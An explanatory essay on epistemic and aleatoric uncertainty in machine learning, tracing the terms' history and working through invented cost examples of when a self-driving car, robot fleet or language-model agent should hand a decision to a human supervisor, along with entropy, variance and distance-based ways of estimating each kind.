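# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty: which one a human supervisor of automation needs

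## The two kinds of uncertainty and what a supervisor has to decide

An automated system's prediction may be wrong because the system has learned too little about the situation (epistemic uncertainty) or because its inputs do not fully determine the outcome, however much it has learned (aleatoric uncertainty). A person supervising the system may need to respond differently to each.

Two camera images from a self-driving car illustrate the difference. The car's neural network, trained on labelled photographs, sorts objects into classes such as car, cyclist and pedestrian. The first image is a clear daylight view of a street sweeper. The training photographs included no street sweepers, so the network has no sound basis for placing it in any class. The second image shows a pedestrian behind a parked van, with only a strip of sleeve visible. The training photographs included many pedestrians,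 some of them behind vans, but the strip could just as well be part of a coat on a railing.

Adding photographs of street sweepers to the training data would remove most of the difficulty with the sweeper. No number of extra photographs would settle what the strip of cloth is, because the image lacks the pixels needed to identify it. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) contains a similar pair of images. It proposes asking a human or another model about an unfamiliar object in plain view, and taking a new picture when the object is not visible.

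Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains, given the model's inputs, however much training data the model has. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, points out that engineers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring additional features, although many definitions call it irreducible. For example, a second camera on the far side of the van would show the pedestrian. Adding that camera changes the model's inputs and therefore the prediction problem, which is one reason researchers dispute whether the distinction is absolute.

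Total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the model's final prediction, and it combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares predicting a coin flip with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50 percent on each answer in both cases, so the total uncertainty is the same, even though a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word and wouldn't help predict the coin flip.

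### Where the words come from

"Aleatoric" comes from *alea*, the Latin for a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge. Philosophers first used the pair for two meanings of probability. *The History of Emergences* (Daston, 2007), an essay on the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1975 book *The Emergence of Probability*, describes them as a degree of belief (epistemic) and a statistical frequency (aleatoric). Hacking traced the double concept to about 1660. In a weather forecast, a 70 percent chance of rain can still mean either how sure the meteorologists are or the share of similar past days on which rain fell.

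Engineers and risk analysts turned the two meanings of probability into two kinds of uncertainty. Analysts of earthquake hazard have used the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" widely since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*. The 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American repository for nuclear waste, kept the two apart in its calculations. The aleatory part covered events that might disrupt the site over 10,000 years, and the epistemic part covered the analysts' inability to settle on single values for many inputs (Helton, Martell and Tierney, 2000, *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*). Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) included the same separation in their guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Recommendations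 for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. In practice, one often contains the other. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) give the example of wind load on a building in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The wind varies at random, but engineers describe that variation from a finite record of past winds, so they could improve their description with more data.

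The terms entered machine learning in the 2010s with a narrower meaning. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, recount that "knowledge" in the engineering literature had included expert judgement, additional variables and the choice of the right type of model. Researchers in deep learning, which uses very large neural networks, tend to assume that the network is flexible enough to represent the truth. On that assumption, only the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, remain to be learned, and more training data makes the estimates of them more precise. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the distinction to networks that label every pixel of a street scene or estimate its depth. They were motivated partly by a fatal crash in May 2016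 involving an assisted driving system.

### What the supervisor can do

A supervisor is a person who watches an automated system and may take over, correct or stop it, such as the driver of a partly automated car or a control-room operator monitoring a dozen delivery robots. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) argues that even when the machine only recommends and the human decides, the team's success depends on whether the human follows and overrides recommendations in the right cases.

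For most of a journey the car doesn't need the driver's help, and the driver may be looking at or thinking about something else when it does. The driver then has to look up, find the object, work out what it is doing and choose a response, while a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres every second. The operator with a dozen robots first has to work out which robot is in trouble and what surrounds it. Any display of uncertainty uses some of this time, so a display that takes longer to interpret than the road ahead is of little use to a driver.

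Leaving the machine alone is often the right choice even when its uncertainty is high. If the network cannot distinguish a van from a small truck and the car would brake for either, the driver gains nothing by stepping in. Watching more closely takes only attention, and it shortens the response if the driver must act later. Slowing or stopping limits the harm of an error and also provides new inputs, because more of the pedestrian comes into view as the car creeps past the parked van. But a car that brakes without visible cause may surprise the traffic behind it, and some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop at all.

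In what engineers call a handover, the machine passes control, or a single decision, to the supervisor, whose judgement replaces the machine's. A handover makes sense for the street sweeper, since most drivers recognise one at a glance. It makes less sense for the strip of sleeve if the driver looks from nearly the same angle as the camera and sees the same strip. By the reasoning of de Jong and colleagues, the driver should take over for the sweeper, but the car should get a better view of the sleeve.

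The distinction matters in practice because of this range of actions. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* uses a bet on a coin to show when the kind of uncertainty is irrelevant. The uncertainty is aleatory before the flip and epistemic after it, while the result is still hidden, but a rational person bets the same way at both moments. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent who must decide at once, but they add that decisions often allow refusal, delay or a step that gathers information. A supervisor frequently has such options. Some classifiers also have a "reject option", which lets the program withhold its answer and issue a warning when a case is too hard.

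### Basic statistical vocabulary

A classifier such as the network in the car usually outputs a probability for each class, for instance 80 percent pedestrian and 20 percent other. Calibration describes how well these probabilities match what happens. If the network is calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the objects to which it assigns an 80 percent probability of being a pedestrian are pedestrians. Because calibration is measured over many cases, a calibrated forecast can still be useless to a supervisor, who needs to know about the case at hand. For example, a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated over the year but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

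Entropy is a single number, usually given in bits, that measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain. With two possible outcomes, it is highest, at 1 bit, when each has a probability of 50 percent. It falls to about 0.47 bits at 90 and 10 percent, and to about 0.08 bits at 99 and 1 percent.

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and researchers interpret disagreement among its members as epistemic uncertainty. Engineers commonly build one by training the same neural network design several times, as *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) describes, starting each run from different random parameters. The members should give similar answers where training data are plentiful, but they may disagree where data are thin.

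Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can distinguish cases that have the same averaged prediction. In an idealised ensemble of four networks, each assigns 50 percent to "pedestrian" for the strip of sleeve. For the street sweeper, two networks assign 95 percent to "truck" and two assign 5 percent. The average is 50 percent in both cases, so with only two classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty, is 1 bit in both.

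Training and running several large networks takes a lot of computation, and Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Kendall and Gal keep it active after training and run the same image through the network many times. Each run uses a slightly different network, and the variation among the answers is used in place of the disagreement among an ensemble's networks. Both methods are the basis of estimators, which are procedures that compute a number meant to measure one kind of uncertainty. An estimator labeled "epistemic" can still respond to something other than epistemic uncertainty.

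An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the model was trained on. The street sweeper is an example, but the half-visible pedestrian is not if the training photographs included similar scenes. A network can fail on out-of-distribution inputs, but it may also classify a strange new lorry correctly and misclassify an ordinary cyclist at dusk.

Engineers turn an uncertainty score into a warning by choosing a threshold above which an alarm sounds. A false alarm is a warning about a case the machine would have handled correctly, and a missed failure is an error without a warning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that assigned about 83 percent certainty to the wrong label, "typewriter keyboard". An alarm that responds only to low certainty might well miss such an error.

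Suppose a car handles five scenes and fails in two of them. The uncertainty scores are 0.9 and 0.4 for the failures and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for the successes. A threshold of 0.45 catches one failure, misses the other and produces one false alarm. A threshold of 0.3 catches both failures and produces the same false alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) assesses the score without a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case (here, a failure) scores higher than a random negative case (here, a success). The five scenes give six pairs of one failure and one success, and the failure scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

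An alarm with a high AUROC can still give more false warnings than a supervisor can tolerate if failures are rare. If 100 of 100,000 scenes are failures, and the alarm sounds in 90 percent of the failures and 5 percent of the successes, the supervisor hears 90 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than 2 in 100 warnings are correct, and a supervisor who meets that ratio every day has some reason to start ignoring them.

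### Three questions about an uncertainty warning

Whether a display of uncertainty can help a supervisor depends in part on which kind predicts that the automation will fail. Aleatoric uncertainty, as with the strip of sleeve, can lead to a collision as easily as epistemic uncertainty, which marks what the system has not learned, as with the street sweeper. Total uncertainty, which covers both, may predict failures better than either kind alone. But a measure that predicts when the automation will fail does not necessarily predict when a human would do better.

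A second question is whether current estimators separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Separation, also called disentanglement, means that each estimator responds only to its own kind. Leakage occurs when an estimator also responds to changes in the other kind. If the epistemic estimate rises whenever the camera's view is blocked, a display based on it will prompt the driver to take over for the sleeve as well as for the sweeper.

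A signal that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty can mislead people. If the same amber light is used for both, the driver knows that something is wrong but not whether to take the wheel or to slow down and look again. The driver's response also depends on reliance, the degree to which a person follows the machine's output. Warnings can correct reliance that is too high, but they can also push it too low. Separate signals might prevent some of these errors if drivers can understand them in the time they have.

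## Theory: which kind of uncertainty a supervisor can act on

Researchers often justify separating the two kinds of uncertainty by what a person could do with a hard case. De Jong and colleagues would ask a human about an unfamiliar object, because a person may recognise something the classifier has not learned. They would take a new picture of a hidden object, because nobody can classify an object that the photograph doesn't show. On this reasoning, of the two kinds, only high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to hand the case to a person.

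The argument depends on two assumptions: the person has learned something about the unfamiliar object that the machine has not, and the person has no better view of the hidden object than the machine does. Both are reasonable for an annotator who looks at the same small image of an everyday object as the network, but either can fail in a car.

### Three cases with invented numbers

As a hypothetical example, suppose a self-driving car comes up to an obstacle, and its network will be wrong about the obstacle with a probability of 0.30. A failure counts as a loss of 100 units. A handover counts as a loss of 2 units, for the interruption to the driver and the awkward transfer of control. Leaving the machine in charge therefore has an expected loss of 0.30 × 100 = 30 units. Handing over has an expected loss of 2 units plus 100 times the probability that the driver errs. The machine's error probability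 is the same in all three cases.

| Situation | Machine's uncertainty | Driver's error probability | Expected cost of a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object in clear view | Epistemic | 0.03 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Fog that blinds both camera and driver | Aleatoric | 0.28 | 2 + 28 = 30 |
| Glare in the camera, while the driver can see | Aleatoric | 0.03 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

The results for the unfamiliar object and the fog match what de Jong and colleagues would expect. A handover saves 25 units for the object but nothing in the fog, because the driver can see little more than the camera. Slowing down works much better in the fog. If it adds 4 units for lost time and risk from the traffic behind, and lowers the machine's error probability to 0.05 as the obstacle comes into range, the total is 9 units.

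Glare is an exception because the driver can resolve the uncertainty even though it is aleatoric. The engineers already trained the network on thousands of images with a low sun in the lens, so more of them would not help. The washed-out pixels contain too little information to identify the obstacle, but the driver, sitting behind a sun visor, can see that it is a cyclist. Handing over gives a loss of 5 units, the same as for the unfamiliar object, while slowing would give a loss of 9 even if it helped as much in glare as in fog. A car that hands over only on epistemic uncertainty would therefore miss the better option.

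The general rule follows from comparing the two costs. A handover is cheaper than leaving the machine in charge when

machine's error probability − driver's error probability > cost of a handover ÷ cost of a failure.

The left side of the inequality is the human advantage, meaning how much less likely the supervisor is to err than the machine in the same situation. The right side is 2 ÷ 100, or 0.02. The human advantage is 0.27 for the unfamiliar object and for the glare, but 0.02 in the fog, which is why the two costs are equal there. The kind of uncertainty doesn't appear in the inequality, so it helps with the handover decision only as a clue to how well the driver would do.

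The clue can also mislead in the other direction. If the unfamiliar object is a piece of roadworks machinery that the driver has never seen either, and the driver errs with probability 0.28, the expected loss with a handover is 30 units, the same as without one, even though the machine's uncertainty is epistemic. A late warning has a similar effect. A driver who would recognise a street sweeper given enough time, but has two seconds to look up and react, might err with probability 0.25, which reduces the benefit of the handover from 25 units to 3. The machine may also cope with a strange object better than its uncertainty suggests. If it would handle a new type of lorry correctly 98 percent of the time, the expected loss is 2 units if it is left alone and 5 if it calls a driver who errs with probability 0.03.

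Fog and glare are classed as the same kind of uncertainty, but a car should slow down in fog and hand over to the driver in glare. Even perfect measurements of the car's epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would not be enough to produce this behavior, so the designer also has to find out what the driver can see.

### Different inputs, different models

The glare case shows that an uncertainty can move from one kind to the other. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that this can happen whenever any part of the learning problem changes: its inputs, its possible outcomes, the type of model or the probability distribution that produces the data. In their example, two classes of points overlap when the learner has only one measurement of each point and lie apart when it has two. The second measurement removes the aleatoric uncertainty, as a second camera would for the pedestrian behind the van.

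Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect added inputs to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. If a manufacturer adds a second camera to a car, for example, the car's network may need many more training images before it can use both views well. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen likewise argue that in engineering, an uncertainty that is aleatory in one model may be epistemic in another.

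In these terms, the driver and the network are different learners with different problems. The driver hears sirens, sees the road from another angle and may remember that there is a school around the corner. The driver can also identify more kinds of object. A network that sorts every object into car, cyclist or pedestrian cannot label one a street sweeper, however clear the image. An uncertainty estimate computed for the network reflects its own inputs, classes and training, not the driver's.

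De Jong and colleagues qualify their own argument by warning that users of a decision support system often have access to more features than the model. A person may therefore still make a better-informed estimate when the model has high aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. For instance, a doctor who has examined a patient can know things that are missing from the scan the software reads. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise recommends that designers of uncertainty displays consider what information the human and the machine each have.

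Designers can often answer that question in advance. The operator of a dozen delivery robots may see each street only through the robot's own camera. When the sun shines into the lens, the operator gets the same washed-out picture as the network and might err at a rate of 0.28, as the driver does in fog. Handing over then incurs a loss of 30 units, and the robot should stop or turn its camera instead. The advice to hand over on epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty therefore suits this operator much better than it suits a driver with an independent view of the road.

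### Reducible by training is not the same as reducible now

More training data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, but engineers may take weeks or months to collect photographs and retrain the network. The driver has only a few seconds to judge one street sweeper, so whether the driver can resolve the case depends on what they already know.

Even for the engineers, "more data" is ambiguous. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much data is added from the usual source. In the paper's example, inputs are either type 0 or type 1. All the training examples are type 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. Every type 1 input has the same label, a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The type 0 examples contain no information about this bit, so even after a million of them a model is still 1 bit uncertain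 about a type 1 label. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic, since anyone who knew the bit could predict the label perfectly. A single labelled type 1 example would remove the uncertainty by revealing the bit.

Young also derives bounds that extend the result to training sets with a few type 1 examples and to labels that are sometimes wrong. If 1 training example in 10,000 is of type 1, and its label matches the hidden bit 90 percent of the time, his lower bound implies that, on average, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,000 examples.

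Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove. He objects that a single epistemic number doesn't distinguish between the need for more data and the need for different data. If a company's cars record images only by day and the city's street sweepers work at night, another year of daytime driving will not teach the network what a sweeper looks like. A driver who recognises the sweeper supplies the missing observation at once and resolves the present case, but the network learns from it only if somebody records the driver's answer and trains the network on it.

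A person may thus be able to help now whether or not more training data would help later. With the sweeper, both the driver and more training images would help. With the glare, only the driver can help. With the unknown roadworks machine, more training images would help in the long run, but the driver can't identify the machine any better than the network can. In the fog, neither the driver nor more training images would help.

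### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collected the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in use and found that several contradict one another, although the argument so far relies on a single meaning for each. Some researchers equate epistemic uncertainty with the number of models that still fit the training data. Others define it as how much those models disagree in their predictions, as how far an input lies from the training examples, or as what remains of the total uncertainty after subtracting an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

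These definitions can give very different results in the same case. For example, a learner has to estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian, and after training only two models remain plausible, one giving a probability of 1 and the other 0. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by disagreement between the models. It is close to zero if it is measured by the number of plausible models, because training has ruled out all but two. By that measure, it would be highest if every probability from 0 to 1 were equally plausible. If it is measured by distance from the training examples, it depends on how many similar images the learner has seen.

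Here the disagreement measure is the useful one for a supervisor. If the two remaining models are equally plausible, a system that picks one of them is wrong half the time, but an alarm that counts plausible models would stay silent. This judgement applies to one contrived case. Careful theoretical arguments support both definitions, and neither was designed as a driver warning.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem, which directly affects the handover argument. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that can only fit straight lines to data that follow a curve. Even with unlimited data, the best straight line makes errors, which statisticians call model bias. One group of researchers counts these errors as aleatoric, because no amount of data removes them while the learner is limited to straight lines. Another counts only the variation in the outcome at each input, arguing that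 a richer type of model would remove the rest.

A person who looked at the same data would notice the curve and predict better than the line. So if model bias counts as aleatoric, a human can have a large advantage over the machine when aleatoric uncertainty is high, even with the same inputs. The claim that nobody could do better holds only under the narrower definition, which excludes model bias.

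How much this matters depends on the network. Hüllermeier and Waegeman share the usual assumption in deep learning that a very flexible network has almost no model bias. But engineers often regularise a network, which means restricting it during training so that it doesn't memorise its examples. De Jong and colleagues note that in a strictly regularised model, some epistemic uncertainty might appear as aleatoric uncertainty. A supervisor who didn't know about the regularisation would take the reading as a sign that the scene itself was unclear.

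*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes such conflicts to the use of two words for too many quantities. Researchers want to know how uncertainty would change with more data, how well a model predicts, and how widely outcomes vary. The relevant quantity for a supervisor's display is a different one, the probability that a particular person would do better than the automation, and none of the definitions that Kirchhof and colleagues list refers to it.

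### Questions that a language-model agent can ask

The two labels are harder still to apply when the machine can ask the person for information. Kirchhof and colleagues consider agents built on large language models, which converse with a user and carry out tasks over several steps. In their example, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. Even an agent with the release date for every country could give the wrong one. Further training would not fix this, because only the user knows which country they mean.

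If the model's input is the conversation so far, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because the text leaves the answer open. But the user can remove it with a one-word reply, so it can just as reasonably be called epistemic if the replies the agent could still obtain are counted. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already described the same switch in engineering. As Kirchhof and colleagues retell it, an uncertainty is epistemic while the engineer still plans to gather information and becomes aleatoric when the engineer decides to stop. It becomes epistemic again if the engineer later thinks of another measurement.

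Recent work uses both labels for uncertainty that a machine can reduce by asking a person questions. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) treats clarification as a way to resolve aleatoric uncertainty. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) instead uses "epistemic" for everything that a person's further answers would reveal. In its example, a teacher who has seen a student answer a very large number of questions could predict the student's later answers, apart from random slips. Since the machine asks a person questions in both works, a designer who knew only the label could not decide from it whether the machine should ask.

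In the terms of the cost example, a clarifying question is a very small handover. The human advantage is large because the user knows what the request meant, and answering takes only a little of the user's patience. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that asking has limits. Users can usually explain their task, but they may not know a missing fact any better than the agent does. An agent that asks too often will lose its user's interest, but if it never asks, it has to give a long answer covering every reading or choose a reading without telling the user.

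Unclear requests are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues that found ambiguities in 56 percent of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite tests in which the best model recognised ambiguous questions with 57 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. People judged only 53 percent of the follow-up questions in those tests helpful. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023, so these test results are a poor guide to current systems. The ambiguity of the questions, however, doesn't depend on the model.

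### Estimating the human's error directly

If human advantage determines whether a handover is worthwhile, a designer can try to estimate that advantage without first sorting the machine's uncertainty into kinds. Learning-to-defer methods do this. According to Lin and colleagues, the best possible rule is to defer when the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. This is the inequality from the driving example, with estimates in place of the invented probabilities. The rule may not select the cases in which the model is most uncertain, because the expert may do just as poorly on some of them.

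The training data for such a method typically include the input, the correct answer and a human expert's answer for each case. Training penalizes the system for its own errors on the cases it keeps, and for the expert's errors and time on the cases it defers. The system can then learn, for example, that the radiologists are reliable on fractures but much less so on one type of faint shadow, and keep the shadows even when it is unsure about them. Because training takes the expert's answers into account, the system can also specialize in the cases that people find hard.

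*ReDAct* (2026) describes a system that hands over decisions without modeling the second decision-maker. A small language model proposes each of an agent's actions, and a program computes an uncertainty score for the proposal. If the score exceeds a threshold, a larger, more expensive language model chooses the action instead. The score measures only the small model's uncertainty, which is sensible here because the paper assumes that anyone indifferent to cost would use the large model at every step. The same assumption doesn't hold for a human supervisor. For example, a driver who has been looking at a phone for ten minutes may be worse than the car at most things and better at a few.

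The main obstacle to learning to defer is getting data on people's decisions. Radiologists already leave written opinions on thousands of scans. The equivalent for driving would be a record of what the driver would have done in each scene, given the same late warning and view of the road. Cars in normal use record this only for scenes in which the driver took over, and drivers may take over mostly when they are alert or the danger is obvious. Engineers can stage the other scenes in a simulator, but this costs money and is less realistic.

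Estimating drivers' error rate precisely also takes many observations. If drivers make 3 errors in 100 recorded takeovers, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true error rate runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.5 percent. A designer would need such a sample for each type of situation, and the average would still not separate an experienced driver in the morning from a tired novice at night.

Unfamiliar objects are the hardest case for these methods. A learned estimate of the driver's error depends on past examples, and the data contain no examples of drivers meeting such objects. A measure of epistemic uncertainty could help here by showing that both the network's answer and the estimate of the driver's error are unreliable. The designer can then fall back on the general observation that people recognise many things that networks have not learned.

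Lin and colleagues extend the idea to agents that act over many steps. They define an "intervention advantage" and argue that the likelihood of failure is not the key question for a supervisor deciding whether to step in. An agent may be almost certain to fail because the file it needs doesn't exist, and correcting its next command would change nothing. Another may be doing well but be one confirmation away from deleting the wrong folder, and a brief interruption would help a great deal.

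### The case for keeping the distinction

Some engineers have doubted that separating epistemic from aleatory uncertainty is worth the trouble. In a review published by the National Academies Press, reviewers of the earthquake hazard guidance by Budnitz and colleagues objected that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models the analysts select. They also found no clear rationale for the separation. The guidance did list some uses for it, including easier communication of results and more discipline from the analyst.

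Most researchers who keep the distinction accept that it depends on the model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still recommend the labels because they show where effort could help. An engineer reviewing a week of driving records could respond to high epistemic uncertainty about street sweepers by collecting pictures of them, and to high aleatoric uncertainty in low sun by adding a lens hood or a second camera. An engineer who confused the two would buy cameras that the network cannot yet use, or pay people to label thousands of images in which nothing is visible.

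The kind of uncertainty also affects what the car can do for itself during the trip. Creeping forward helps in fog or behind a parked van, but it does little when the uncertainty is about a street sweeper already in full view. The labels therefore help predict how much slowing down would reduce the machine's error, and this prediction doesn't depend on the driver. Of the three actions in the worked example, the distinction is a good guide to slowing and a weaker guide to the handover.

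*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* adds a reason that applies to people who can wait. A forecast that an event will happen 20 percent of the time looks the same whether it is based on ten past cases or ten thousand. If the display also shows the range of rates consistent with the evidence, the reader can see how risky it would be to act on the single figure now and can decide to wait for more information. A driver rarely has time to wait, but a doctor or an operator whose robot has already stopped may well have it.

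Despite their criticism, Kirchhof and colleagues do not want to abolish the terms, which they consider useful in training, particularly for choosing which examples people should label next. They ask authors to state which definition they mean and what they want to use it for. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an online version of their argument published in ICLR Blogposts, suggests starting from the task. It describes a system that first checks whether an input is too far from the training data and then how uncertain the classifier is. Either check can stop the system from answering, and nobody has to settle what each one measures in theory.

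Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also argue that epistemic uncertainty can make failures depend on one another. This argument has received less attention in the debate about handovers, but it matters to anyone who supervises several machines. An operator might supervise twelve delivery robots, each with a 1 percent chance of needing help in a given hour. If the causes are unrelated, such as a passer-by briefly blocking one camera, two or more robots will need help in the same hour about 0.6 percent of the time. But all twelve run the same network. If the cause is a new type of kerbside bin that the network was not trained on, and the city puts it out everywhere at once, all twelve will need help together in 1 percent of hours. The average number of calls is the same in both cases. The operator can leave the other robots running when a passer-by blocks one camera, but the sensible response to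 the first call about a bin is to stop the whole fleet.

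## Theory: how the two quantities are computed and where the mathematics limits them

A classifier outputs a single set of probabilities, which doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. To estimate that, engineers usually run several models on the same input and compare their answers, or measure how far the input lies from the training data.

### Splitting the entropy of a classifier

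The most common method for classifiers uses entropy. The entropy of a prediction is the sum of −p × log p over all classes, where p is the probability of a class. A logarithm to base 2 gives the result in bits and the natural logarithm gives it in nats, with 1 bit equal to 0.693 nats. All entropies from here on are in nats. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the probabilities from all the models and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
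2. Take the entropy of each model's own prediction and average these entropies. This is the aleatoric estimate.
3. Subtract the aleatoric estimate from the total. The difference, which information theorists call mutual information, is the epistemic estimate.

If we knew which model was right, only the uncertainty in that model's own prediction would remain. The rest of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which model to believe.

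Suppose two networks judge whether the road ahead is clear or blocked.

| Probability of "clear" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first row, each network's prediction is certain but the predictions differ, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. In the second, every network makes the same uncertain prediction for the image, so all of it is aleatoric. Real cases usually fall in between. For the street sweeper, two of four networks assigned 95 percent to "truck" and two assigned 5 percent, so the total uncertainty of 0.69 splits into 0.20 aleatoric and 0.49 epistemic.

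The third row is the dangerous one if the road is blocked. Both networks are then wrong and almost certain, yet the epistemic estimate is zero and the aleatoric estimate is close to zero. The row would look the same if both networks were right, because the formulas contain only the networks' outputs and not the state of the road. Any threshold on either number that caught this error would also flag nearly every correct prediction.

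Shared errors of this kind are plausible because the members of an ensemble usually have the same design and learn from the same labeled photographs. Kendall and Gal suggested that a high uncertainty reading might have averted the fatal crash of May 2016, in which the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. An ensemble whose members all made that mistake would not have produced a high reading.

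Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, account for the missing error with a third term, bias, which measures how far the averaged prediction lies from the true probabilities. They draw an outcome from a model's prediction and penalise it according to how improbable it really is. The average penalty is the sum of the aleatoric estimate, the epistemic estimate and the bias. If the true probability of a clear road is 1 percent, the two networks in the third row have a bias of 4.50, compared with an aleatoric estimate of 0.056 and an epistemic estimate of 0. The car can't calculate this bias, because it doesn't have the true probabilities.

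Alamri and colleagues also point out that whether disagreement between models is epistemic depends on how the models are used. If engineers will install one of the two networks and haven't chosen which, the disagreement reflects uncertainty about that choice. If the car always acts on the average of both, the numbers are the same but there is no choice of model left to resolve, because the average is a single predictor and the disagreement is part of its entropy.

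### Splitting the variance of a predicted quantity

A steering system predicts an angle instead of a class, so engineers use variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to measure uncertainty. In Kendall and Gal's method, a network outputs both a predicted value and a variance that indicates how far the correct value typically lies from it.

Nobody has to label the training images with the right variance. The network learns it from the loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce, which for each example is

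squared error ÷ (2 × predicted variance) + ½ × log(predicted variance).

If the predicted angle is wrong by 3 degrees, the loss is 4.5 for a predicted variance of 1, 1.6 for a variance of 9 and 2.3 for a variance of 100. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so over many similar images, training moves the variance towards their average squared error. Because the logarithm grows with the variance, the network cannot minimise the loss by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. Examples with a high predicted variance also count for less in training, which reduces the harm from a few wrong labels.

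Suppose three networks predict steering angles of 2, 2 and 8 degrees, each with a variance of 1. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the predicted variances, which is 1. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the three angles around their mean of 4 degrees, which is (4 + 4 + 16) ÷ 3 = 8. The total is 9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Kendall and Gal use repeated dropout runs instead of separate networks, but the arithmetic is the same. With so few predictions, the result is rough. Statisticians often divide by one less than the number of observations in small samples, which would raise the epistemic estimate from 8 to 12.

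The split can distinguish situations with the same average prediction. Suppose half the networks steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 10 degrees right, each with a variance of 1. The average is straight ahead, the epistemic estimate is 100 and the aleatoric estimate is 1. At a fork where the drivers in the training data turned both ways equally often, every network might predict 0 degrees with a variance of 100. The average is again straight ahead, but all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

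Like the entropy method, this method misses errors that all the networks share. If three networks all predict 2 degrees with a variance of 1 on a bend that requires 20, the epistemic estimate is zero. The predicted variance does little to reveal the error, because the networks learned it from the same training images. Kendall and Gal caution that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data.

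### Distance from the training data

Other estimators measure how unusual the input is, rather than disagreement. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it assigns a class. A program can store the features of the training images and compare each new image's features with them. The simplest version measures the distance to the nearest training image. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance to the centre of a class and adjusts for how much the class varies.

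For instance, suppose the features of trucks have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An image 2 units from the average truck in the first direction has an adjusted distance of 1, which is ordinary. An image 2 units away in the second direction has an adjusted distance of 4, which few trucks reach.

A distance measure needs only one network, and it can detect an unfamiliar input even when all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake. If every network classifies an unfamiliar vehicle as clear road, their disagreement is zero, but the image may still lie far from all the training images. The measure can't detect a shared error on a familiar type of scene, such as one that people labelled wrongly throughout the training data. It also fails if the network gives a strange object nearly the same features as a common one. A street sweeper whose features match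 those of a truck will be close to the training data, however odd it looks to a driver.

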